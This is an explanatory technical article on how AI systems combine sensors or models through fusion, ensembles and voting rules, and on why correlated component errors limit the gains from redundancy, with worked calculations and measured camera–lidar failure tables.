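# Reliability of AI systems that combine learned components with different error rates

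## How AI systems combine several sensors or models

Many AI systems reach a decision by combining several sensors or trained models. A self-driving car combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and some question-answering systems put the same question to several language models and settle on one answer. Engineers usually call this sensor fusion when the inputs come from sensors, and an ensemble when they come from models answering the same question. They hope that when one part is wrong another will be right, so that the whole makes fewer mistakes than its best part. This often works, but a combination can also do worse than its best part alone, and the number of parts is not enough to predict which will happen.

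The system combines the outputs of several *components*, each of which is either one model or one sensor together with the model that interprets its data. The models learn their behaviour from training examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, so a component's error rate cannot be determined from its design. It has to be measured, and the result depends on the test cases.

### A car and a panel

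For example, the sixth-generation system from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Waymo (2026) announced the start of fully autonomous operation with this system. Each kind of input (camera images, lidar points, radar returns, or text for a language model) is a *modality*.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls a camera a passive sensor because it measures light that is already there. It therefore needs good lighting. A camera records colour and fine detail but not distance, which the model that processes its images has to infer. Lidar and radar are active sensors, which emit energy and measure what comes back. Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each echo takes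 to return. This produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions that traces the surfaces around the car. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can work at night, and Waymo (2021) claims that it can pick out a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. It also measures how fast an object is moving, but its picture is coarse, so a return may show that something is ahead without showing what it is.

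A neural network identifies objects, such as pedestrians, from these measurements. Each sensor may have its own network, or one network may process data from all of them. Engineers train these networks on recorded scenes in which people have marked the objects. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes how a network typically extracts visual patterns from several camera images and projects them onto a map of the ground. The output is a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a confidence score. A component can therefore fail because fog has blurred its input, or because the input is clear but shows a kind of vehicle that was rare in training.

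Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate how the three sensors perform in bad conditions:

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Night | Medium | High | High |

The table's entries are coarse judgements, not measured error rates. In the fog row, camera and lidar both perform poorly, even though they work on different physical principles, so a car that relied on those two alone would have no good sensor in fog.

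The language-model system is simpler to build than the car's. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) tested a design in which three different models respond to the same question, a program reduces each response to a short answer, and the answer with the most votes wins. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for asking several models because models differ in architecture, size and training data, and therefore in what they are good at. Unlike the car's sensors, though, the models all receive identical text, so if the wording of the question is misleading, it is misleading for all of them.

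### Where the data meet

*Fusion* means combining what the components provide, and it can happen at three points. For each point, Wei and colleagues divide the work into the same three steps, in a different order: merging the data, extracting features (the internal numerical summaries that a network computes from its input), and turning features into an output.

*Early fusion* merges the raw data first. For example, the system might project lidar points onto the camera image and pass the result to a single network. No data has been discarded at that stage, so in principle the network can use every detail from both sensors. However, the sensors must be aligned precisely in space and time. Gammelli and colleagues warn that small alignment errors that hardly show in an image grow with distance. An error of one degree displaces a point 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres, enough to move a pedestrian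 from the pavement into the road.

In *feature-level fusion*, each sensor's data first passes through its own network. The system then merges the resulting features, and a shared final stage produces the output. The features are usually merged in a bird's-eye grid, a map of the ground around the car in which each cell collects features from every sensor. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found the same pattern in recent systems that pair cameras with radar.

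In *late fusion*, each component produces its own answer, and the system merges only the answers. This needs little bandwidth, and engineers can replace one component without retraining the others. However, it discards evidence before the merge. Suppose a dim figure at the roadside leaves faint traces in the camera image and the radar return, and neither trace is strong enough for its own detector. The figure then appears on neither detector's list, so merging the lists cannot recover it. A network that received both traces might have detected it.

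Papers draw the boundaries between types of fusion differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* classifies a system that joins features after separate encoders as late fusion, while Wei and colleagues' definition would make it feature-level fusion. For assessing reliability, the label matters less than whether each component produces its own checkable answer. A *channel* is a component, or a group of components, that reaches its own answer without using the others' data. For example, a car that fuses camera and radar in one network but gives lidar its own detector has three modalities but two channels. A safety argument that counts backups has to count channels rather than modalities. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), a study of how much testing redundant systems need, accordingly considers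 subsystems that can each trigger a detection without fusion.

Language models can also be combined at different stages. Chen and colleagues distinguish methods that act before, during and after the models answer. In the first kind, a router sends the question only to the model that seems most suitable. In the second, the system blends the models' predictions piece by piece as the text is generated. In the third, the system compares complete answers, as a voting panel does, which is a form of late fusion.

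### Rules for combining answers

A system whose components give separate answers needs a rule for combining them. A *majority vote* takes the answer most components give. When there are only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", two other rules are common. Under an *any-of rule*, the system acts if at least one component reports a detection, and under an *all-of rule*, it acts only if every component does.

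Choosing between the any-of and all-of rules requires distinguishing *misses*, which are failures to report something that is there, from *false alarms*, which are reports of something that is not. Under the any-of rule, the car misses a pedestrian only if every component does, but it brakes whenever any component gives a false alarm. Under the all-of rule, the car brakes for a false alarm only if every component gives it, but it misses a pedestrian if even one component does. Neither rule is safer in general, because a missed pedestrian may be killed, while braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear endangers the traffic behind.

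Panels of language models can also require more agreement than a bare majority. Nair-Kanneganti (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, raised the share of votes that an answer needs and let the ensemble abstain when no answer reached it. The ensemble gave fewer answers, but they were considerably more trustworthy. Requiring every vote to agree is close to the all-of rule. The method suits work such as labelling data, where a person can handle the unanswered questions, but a car at speed cannot hand its decisions to a person in this way.

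The rules so far count every component equally, but a *weighted average* gives some components more influence than others. If lidar puts an obstacle at 40 metres and radar puts it at 44, and the system gives lidar three times the weight, the combined estimate is 41 metres. The share that each component receives is its *reliability weight*. Votes can also be weighted. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, give a toy case in which three of five models favour a wrong answer. Equal weights select the wrong answer, while weights that reflect each model's reliability select the right one. They chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and the result depends on good weights. Weights that favoured the three wrong models would give the wrong answer an even larger share of the vote.

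A feature-level network has no explicit weight for each sensor that an engineer can read or adjust. Training determines how much each sensor influences the output and can set that influence badly. This is one cause of *negative fusion*, in which a combination performs worse than its best component alone.

### Backup, extra information and two ways to fail

Waymo describes its sensors as giving complementary, overlapping views, and separately says that redundancy provides safe backup. *Redundancy* means that several components can do the same task, so one can cover for another. For example, lidar and radar both measure the distance to the car in front, so if one fails, the other still provides it. *Complementarity* means that components succeed on different cases or supply different information. For example, radar gives the speed of an approaching object and the camera shows that it is a cyclist.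 If either fails, the other cannot supply the missing information.

Whether sensors are redundant depends on the task, so counting them is not enough to establish redundancy. In a car with cameras, lidar and radar, only the cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light. The only backup for a camera is another camera, and the same fog will impair both. Language models in a panel are redundant because they all attempt every question, but they also complement one another when they are strong in different subjects.

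Whether a backup is used depends on how the first component fails. In an outright failure, no signal arrives, for example because a cable breaks or a model's server returns an error. The system can detect this with a simple check and continue with its remaining components. In *silent degradation*, a component becomes less accurate but keeps producing output as if it were working normally. For example, a sensor's calibration may drift or dirt may build up on its lens, so that the list of objects still arrives on time but with some objects missing. Similarly, a language model can keep producing fluent, confident answers on a subject it handles poorly.

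Protecting against this requires a *run-time monitor*, which checks during operation whether a component or the whole system can be trusted. If the monitor detects a possible problem, the system may enter a *degraded mode*, a restricted form of operation such as driving slowly or pulling over. But monitors can fail too. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports on a US regulator's inquiry into Tesla's driving software, which relies on cameras alone and has a monitor meant to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. In nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian, glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras and the monitor gave no adequate warning. In the crashes the regulator had reviewed, any detection or alert came only immediately before impact. Because the inquiry starts from crashes, it can't show how often the monitor works,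 but it does show that the system kept using cameras that had become unreliable, with no other kind of sensor to check them against.

### Why the usual argument for redundancy is not enough

Engineers have long relied on redundancy. If a system has two pumps but needs only one, the water stops only if both break. If the pumps are alike and break for unrelated reasons, a double failure is far rarer than a single one. A similar argument exists for votes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it for language models: if each member of a committee is right more than half the time, the accuracy of the majority approaches certainty as the committee grows. The proof relies on the law of large numbers, which in this setting requires the members' errors to be more or less unrelated.

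Learned components are rarely equally accurate, and several weak models can outvote a strong one. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that twelve language models voting on medical questions did no better than the best one alone. A component's accuracy also changes with weather, subject matter and time. Gottschalk and colleagues found that image-recognition networks tended to fail on the same pictures even when they shared neither training data nor architecture. *Error correlation* is the degree to which components fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and the *joint failure rate* is the share of cases on which all of them fail. Individual error rates do not determine the joint failure rate. Two components that each fail on 5 cases in 100 might never fail together, or they might fail on the same five, in which case the backup adds nothing.

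The central question is when a combination of unequal, changeable and partly similar components beats its best member, and how anyone could know that it does. Average error rates can't answer this, because they don't show the conditions in which each component makes its errors. In an invented example, a camera component misses 2 pedestrians in 100 by day and 20 in 100 on wet nights, while a radar component misses 6 in 100 in both conditions. If one pedestrian in ten appears on a wet night, the camera misses just under 4 in 100 on average, which makes it look better than the radar. A system that set its reliability weights from these averages would therefore favour the camera even on wet nights, when it misses more than three times as many pedestrians as the radar.

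In the pool of nine small language models that Rozza and colleagues assembled, one of the weakest models overall scored highest in mathematics, ahead of the model with the best overall score. That ranking is rough because the mathematics set held only 120 problems, but a builder who kept only the top overall scorer would have discarded the pool's best performer in that subject.

A system can adjust the weight it gives each sensor as conditions change. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car in a storm whose camera readings begin to differ from the system's predictions. The system treats the camera as less certain, relies more on radar for distance and speed, and restores the camera's weight once the rain clears and its readings match the predictions again. This works as long as the problem produces unexpected readings, but if the camera's model never reports a pedestrian, the system has no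 reading to check.

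## Measuring the errors of each component and the errors they share

An assessor can count the pedestrians that a camera model misses by testing it on recorded scenes in which people have marked every pedestrian, since a system cannot count such misses in operation. To compare two components, A and B, the assessor runs each alone on these labelled cases and sorts every case into one of four groups: both right, only A right, only B right, or neither right. The four counts give each component's error rate and the joint failure rate.

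### The joint error table

Both components must process the same cases. If the camera's error rate comes from one set of recordings and the lidar's from another, the assessor can't tell which failures coincide. The components also need the same definition of error. For object detectors, that means one rule for how closely a reported position must match the labeled one, and a fixed confidence threshold below which the assessor ignores a report. A higher threshold removes false alarms but adds misses, so the results hold only for the chosen threshold.

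For models that answer questions, it helps to divide the "neither right" group again by whether the two models give the same wrong answer. Their two votes can together win a vote if they agree, but are split if they don't. If a question has only two possible answers, two wrong models always agree.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) filled in such a table for a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They checked 187,544 marked objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. They counted an object as found if the detector's box and the marked box, seen from above, shared more than 30% of the area they covered together. A box too far out of place therefore counted as a miss, even if the detector had noticed that something was there.

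The last column below is calculated from their figures by multiplying the two detectors' miss rates. It shows the share of objects that both would miss if they failed independently.

| Objects | Both found | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
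| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 14.8% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 29.4% |

In the top row, the camera detector missed 53.6% of objects, which includes those that only lidar found and those that neither found. The lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 21.3% of objects (0.536 × 0.398), but they both missed 31.2%. Lidar missed 18.5% of the objects that the camera found and 58.2% of those that the camera missed, where the system needed a backup. Accepting a detection from either sensor would find 68.8% of objects, compared with 60.2% for lidar alone and 78.7% if failures had been independent.

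The overall row mixes easy and hard cases, so the other rows separate the results by condition. Within 10 metres, the camera missed 18.7% of objects and lidar missed 15.6%. If these errors were independent, both detectors would miss 2.9% of objects, but both missed 5.2%. The joint failure rate is much lower at this range, but it still exceeds the rate expected under independence, as it does in all the other rows. Distance alone therefore does not explain why the two detectors fail together.

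Splitting the results can also change the ranking of the components. Lidar found more objects than the camera overall and in every distance band, but the camera found slightly more of the traffic cones, 47.0% against 44.5%. However, each split leaves fewer cases in each group, and measuring a rare joint failure takes a great many cases. That requirement becomes a serious obstacle to showing that the whole system is safe.

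### What the split reveals about camera and lidar

The share of objects that only the camera found rises as objects get smaller, from 2.9% of trucks to 16.8% of traffic cones. The share is highest between 10 and 30 metres, where designers usually expect lidar to do well. Cao and colleagues explain that lidar points are already sparse at that distance, while the camera image still has enough detail to show a small object.

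They conclude that an object's size, rather than its distance, determines which sensor detects it. Their figures support this if the claim is only about which of the two sensors detects the object. Distance has more influence on whether either sensor detects it. The share of objects that both sensors missed rises from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50 metres.

Error rates also depend on combinations of conditions. The camera was the only detector to find about two-thirds of the nearby traffic cones that returned very few lidar points, compared with 8.6% of objects overall. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few lidar points. A table split only by distance would not show that the gap between the detectors also varies with direction. Lidar led the camera by 7 percentage points in front of the car and by 20 points behind it, probably because the rear camera has a wider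 lens.

These percentages depend on the particular detectors as well as the kinds of sensor. When Cao and colleagues replaced StreamPETR with FCOS3D, a weaker camera detector, the share of objects that only the camera found fell from 13.7% to 6.4% for pedestrians and from 5.3% to 2.6% for cars. The share was still higher for pedestrians than for cars, and the same was true in two other driving datasets. A builder can therefore expect a similar pattern but has to measure the rates again with the detectors that the car will use.

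The table also covers only misses. A detector that reported imaginary pedestrians on every street would score no worse, so an assessor needs a second table for false alarms. Cao and colleagues also did not examine weather or lighting. A separate table for rainy scenes would show whether the two miss rates rise together in rain, even though, as they argue, labelling a whole scene as rainy cannot explain why the camera found one pedestrian in it and missed the next.

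Cao and colleagues also turned their measurements into a *reliability map*, which estimates the share of objects each detector would find in each cell of a grid on the ground around the car. The estimate uses only the cell's distance, its direction and the density of lidar points, all of which are available before the system detects anything. They fitted the map on one set of scenes, used it to adjust the weight of camera and lidar features in four existing fusion networks, and tested the networks on other scenes.

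They scored the networks by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with misses and false alarms. The map added 1.3 points to one network, 1.1 to another and 0.4 to a third. The fourth already adapted its weights well, and its gain of 0.1 was too small to distinguish from chance. In the network that gained 1.1 points, the same extra training without the map added only 0.3, and a random map lowered the score by 0.2, so most of the gain came from the measurements. The gains are modest, but the map also lets an assessor look up how much the system would rely on each sensor at any position and compare that with the counts, which is impossible when the weights are inside a network.

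### Why components fail on the same cases

Software engineers met this problem long before anyone combined neural networks. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The original argument for the method relied on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those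 of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs, roughly a tenth as many. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Some programs failed on the same inputs as programs from the other university, so the shared failures did not come from students copying a classmate. In one case, a program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second failed.

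The experiment covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that its results were conclusive for other software. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the work.

The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that the benefit depends on whether those versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different models and three programming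 languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their experiment. Both studies used the same problem, so the second confirms the first but doesn't show how far the result extends to other tasks.

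Dependent failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but need not remove it. Among the agents' programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in the 1986 data the average group of three was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a builder can infer little about the reliability of a chosen group from the average over many possible groups.

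Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why independent work does not produce independent failures. Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write for the task. Let *t* be the difficulty of a case, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on it. For any one case, two separately drawn programs both fail with probability *t* × *t*. Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is therefore

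E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t)

where E[t] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single program, and Var(t) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from case to case. The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with a failure probability of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 41%. The average program fails on 5% of cases, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of cases. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², which is 1.69%, almost seven times as high. Even though the programs were written without copying, both fail mostly on the hard cases. When one fails, the case is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

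The same reasoning applies to neural networks and is consistent with the shared failures that Gottschalk and colleagues found. It also explains the effect of splitting the table, because if all the cases in a row were equally hard for detectors of a given kind, the variance within that row would be zero and the excess of joint failures would disappear. The excess persists in the nuScenes data, so each distance band must still contain a mixture of easy and hard objects, such as large vehicles in plain view and pedestrians half hidden behind them.

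Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population, so that a case that is hard for one is hard for all. A camera detector and a lidar detector do not fit that assumption, because darkness can defeat a camera without affecting lidar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each case, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the joint failure rate becomes

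E[t₁t₂] = E[t₁]E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

The covariance, Cov(t₁, t₂), is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose two components each fail on 10% of cases in a test set that is half day and half night. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of cases. Suppose instead that their failures are independent only within the day cases and within the night cases. If each component fails on 2% of cases by day and 18% by night, the joint failure rate is 1.64%. If the second component has the opposite pattern, the joint rate falls to 0.36%, although each component still fails on 10% of cases overall.

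Designers choose sensors that work on different physical principles to try to obtain this second pattern, but the nuScenes figures show that this does not guarantee it. Camera and lidar each found objects that the other missed, but distant and small objects were hard for both to detect, and the overall covariance was clearly positive.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so builders want to estimate error rates from unlabelled data by observing how often components agree. This is possible under strong assumptions. Suppose several components answer the same yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and each has an error probability *p* that is the same whether the true answer is yes or no.

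Two components agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂

This becomes simpler if each component has a score c = 1 − 2p, which is 1 for a perfect component and 0 for one that guesses. Then

2a − 1 = c₁c₂

A single pair of components gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough to solve for either. Three components form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the results for the two pairs that include component 1, dividing by the result for the remaining pair, and taking the square root gives *c*₁.

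Suppose the first two components agree on 82% of questions and each agrees with the third on 66%. The three products are then 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32. For the first component, 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32 is 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and its error rate is 0.1. The second component has the same error rate. For the third, 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 is 0.16, so *c*₃ is 0.4 and its error rate is 0.3. The agreement rates are enough to identify the weak component and calculate its error rate, but only if we assume that most components do better than guessing. Without that assumption, the components could instead be wrong on 90%, 90% and 70% of questions, because they would then agree equally often.

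Correlated errors are a more serious problem. The same calculation treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so shared mistakes lower its estimates of the components' error rates. If the true error rates are still 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, but the first two components are wrong together on 5% of questions instead of the 1% that independence predicts, those two agree on 90% of questions. The calculation then puts their error rates at about 0.05, half the true value, and the third component's at 0.32. If the first two always failed together, they would agree on every question and appear to be perfect.

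More general methods relax some of these assumptions. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates a separate error rate for each component and each true answer, so a detector can have different rates of misses and false alarms. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates the error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the results settle. Later *spectral methods* use linear algebra to recover the error rates from the whole matrix of agreements between components. In their basic forms, both still assume that errors are independent once the true answer is known, and varying difficulty undermines that assumption.

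Detectors add another difficulty, because unlabelled data contain no record of an object that every component misses. In the nuScenes test, someone without labels would have seen only the 68.8% of objects that at least one detector found. Lidar found 81.5% of the objects that the camera had found. If failures were independent, lidar would find the same share of all objects. Under that assumption, the estimated number of objects missed by both detectors is about 5 for every 100 real objects, but the true number was 31.

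A builder therefore needs at least a labelled sample in which people have marked objects without relying on the detectors' output. A change in agreement between the detectors can still be a useful alarm during operation, but high agreement does not establish a low error rate.

### Coverage and certainty for groups of detectors

The joint error table quickly becomes unwieldy with more than two components, since five produce 32 combinations of right and wrong. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) propose two summary measures that do not depend on how the system combines the detectors' answers. For each image, they list all the real objects and all the false reports. *Coverage* is 1 minus the share of this list that every detector got wrong, and *certainty* is 1 minus the share that at least one detector got wrong. Both are averaged over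 the test images.

For example, two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. With no false reports, coverage is two-thirds and certainty is one-third. Older versions of these measures were calculated on whole images, so both measures would be zero because neither detector got the entire image right. If only misses are counted and all the objects are pooled, the camera and lidar in the nuScenes test would have a coverage of 68.8% and a certainty of 37.8%.

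Coverage is thus the opposite of the joint failure rate, extended to include false alarms that every detector gives. Nagao and Machida treat the two measures as limits on what voting can achieve. No vote can correct an error that every detector makes, and they assume that a vote will keep whatever every detector gets right. The gap between the limits shows how much depends on the voting rule.

They tested the measures on images from a driving simulator. Going from one detection model to five raised coverage from 80.6% to 95.6% but lowered certainty from 80.6% to 62.8%. Combining similar models raised coverage less than combining different ones. Two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, together reached 84.5% coverage, while the best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, reached 92.9%. SSD had scored lowest in the initial comparison of five models.

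Low certainty is harder to interpret. Nagao and Machida recommend extending a pair of models with a third that has low certainty with both, since this suggests that it succeeds on different objects. But certainty also falls if the third model is inaccurate, so a builder should check the third model's error rate first.

High coverage does not ensure good performance. In another test, Nagao and Machida ran one model on images from up to five cameras mounted side by side. Going from one camera to five raised coverage from 80.6% to 90.3%, but mAP under an any-of rule fell from 52.2 to 38.7. The test put the side cameras at a disadvantage by counting only objects visible from the centre, but it still shows that performance can fall as coverage rises.

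The same happened with FCOS and SSD. FCOS alone scored 57.0. Combined with SSD, it scored 55.1 when the system accepted reports from either model and 44.5 when it required both to agree. The pair had the highest coverage of all 21 but showed negative fusion under both rules. At least one of the two models was right about most of the objects in the list, but neither rule provided a way to identify which one.

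## Calculating when another component makes a vote or an alarm better or worse

A builder who has measured the components' error rates can calculate whether a vote will make fewer errors than the best component before combining them. The calculation is simplest if the components are assumed to fail independently. Real components usually share some failures, so this assumption tends to make the combination look more reliable than it is. A combination that does worse than its best component even under this assumption is rarely worth building.

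### A majority vote of three

Suppose three components, A, B and C, answer the same yes-or-no question. A is wrong with probability *p*, and B and C are each wrong with probability *q*. If B and C are both wrong, which happens with probability *q*², the majority is wrong whatever A answers. If only one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), A has the deciding vote and is wrong with probability *p*. The majority's error rate is therefore

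q² + 2pq(1 − q) = 2pq − 2pq² + q²

| Error of A | Error of B and of C | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.6% |

With three equal components, the vote removes almost three-quarters of the errors. It still helps when B and C are twice as error-prone as A. In the last row, however, adding B and C to A makes the system slightly worse, which is negative fusion.

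To find where the gain turns into a loss, note that the vote overrides A only when B and C both contradict it. This corrects a mistake by A with probability p(1 − q)², and it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)q². The vote beats A alone only if corrections are more frequent, which means that

p/(1 − p) > (q/(1 − q))²

Each ratio gives the odds that a component is wrong. If B and C are each wrong 20% of the time, their odds are 1 to 4. Squaring those odds gives 1 to 16, so the vote beats A only if A is wrong more than about 5.9% of the time (1 in 17). If B and C are each wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.2%. Adding two components with 10% error rates can therefore improve on a single component with a 2% error rate, even though each added component is wrong five times as often. If all three error rates differ, the vote beats A only if A's odds of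 being wrong exceed the product of B's and C's.

The vote can improve much more on B and C. It is wrong less often than either of them alone whenever *p* is below one half, because A is then right more than half the time when they disagree. If B and C are wrong 20% of the time and A is wrong 45% of the time, the majority is wrong 18.4% of the time. A very weak component can therefore be worth adding to two equal ones but not to a single strong one.

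### How much weight each component should get

A system can also keep all three components and give the better ones more weight. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 which weights are best, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same kind of rule. A component with error rate *p* should receive the weight

w = ln((1 − p)/p)

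According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013), no other way of combining the components' answers has a lower error rate than the weighted majority rule if the components fail independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the builder knows the true error rates. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates the rule, with a proof, for combining expert models.

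The formula follows from how each answer changes the odds. Before any component answers, the odds between yes and no are even. An answer from a component with a 20% error rate multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. When answers are independent, their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the system can add up the weights on each side.

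In the table's last row, A has a weight of 2.94, while B and C have 1.39 each, or 2.77 together. The system should therefore follow A even when B and C both disagree with it. In that case the odds favour A by only 19 to 16, so A is right about 54% of the time. If A's error rate were 10%, its weight would be 2.20, and the system should follow B and C when they both disagree with A.

With three components that are all better than chance, the ideal weights always produce either a plain majority vote or a decision by the best component alone. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, a 1984 article on combining expert judgements, treats these as special cases of one rule, with weighted votes between them. These weighted votes become possible with more components. Suppose that two more components, each with a 20% error rate, join A, B and C. The best rule then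 follows A unless all four others disagree with it. It is wrong 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a plain majority of the five and 5% for A alone. Adding all four weaker components to A is therefore useful under either rule, although adding only two was harmful.

A component that is wrong half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is wrong more often gets a negative weight, so the system should count its answer as evidence for the opposite. Reversing an answer this way is only safe if the builder is sure of the component's error rate.

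Logarithmic weights depend on the components' error rates, which small tests can estimate badly. A component with a true error rate of 5% has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 test cases. Its estimated weight would then be infinite, and it would override every other component. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cautious alternative for small samples, which sets each weight to the component's share of correct answers minus one half. These weights stay finite, but they give too little influence to a single excellent component. If A, B and C have error rates of 5%, 20% and 20%, their weights would be 0.45, 0.3 and 0.3, so B and C would wrongly overrule A. The logarithmic weights become dependable once every component has given a fair number of both correct and wrong answers in testing, but even well-measured weights become unreliable if a component later becomes less accurate.

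### Alarms from two components

The calculations so far count all errors alike, but an alarm needs separate rates for misses and false alarms. Suppose a strong detector misses 1% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of empty scenes, while a weak one misses 10% and gives a false alarm in 5%. If their errors are independent, the any-of rule multiplies the miss rates:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

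An any-of system avoids a false alarm only if both detectors stay silent, so its false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.05) = 0.05095

This is nearly the sum of the two false-alarm rates. The all-of rule does the reverse, so its false-alarm rate is the product of the two false-alarm rates and its miss rate is nearly the sum of the two miss rates. The last two columns of the table below apply these rates to 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian and 100,000 without one.

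| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detector alone | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| Weak detector alone | 10% | 5% | 100 | 5,000 |
| Any-of | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1 | 5,095 |
| All-of | 10.9% | 0.005% | 109 | 5 |

Under the any-of rule, the detectors' false alarms add up. Most come from the weak detector, so the system gives about as many as that detector does alone. Under the all-of rule, the misses add up, again mostly from the weak detector, so the system misses slightly more pedestrians than that detector does alone.

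Compared with the strong detector alone, the any-of rule detects nine more pedestrians but raises 4,995 more false alarms, or 555 for each additional pedestrian. The all-of rule avoids 95 false alarms but misses 99 more pedestrians, so it makes sense only if a false alarm is at least about as harmful as a miss. If a miss is more harmful than a false alarm, but less than 555 times as harmful, the strong detector should act alone. These ratios depend on how rare pedestrians are. With ten times as many empty scenes per pedestrian, the any-of rule would raise 5,550 extra false alarms for each additional detection.

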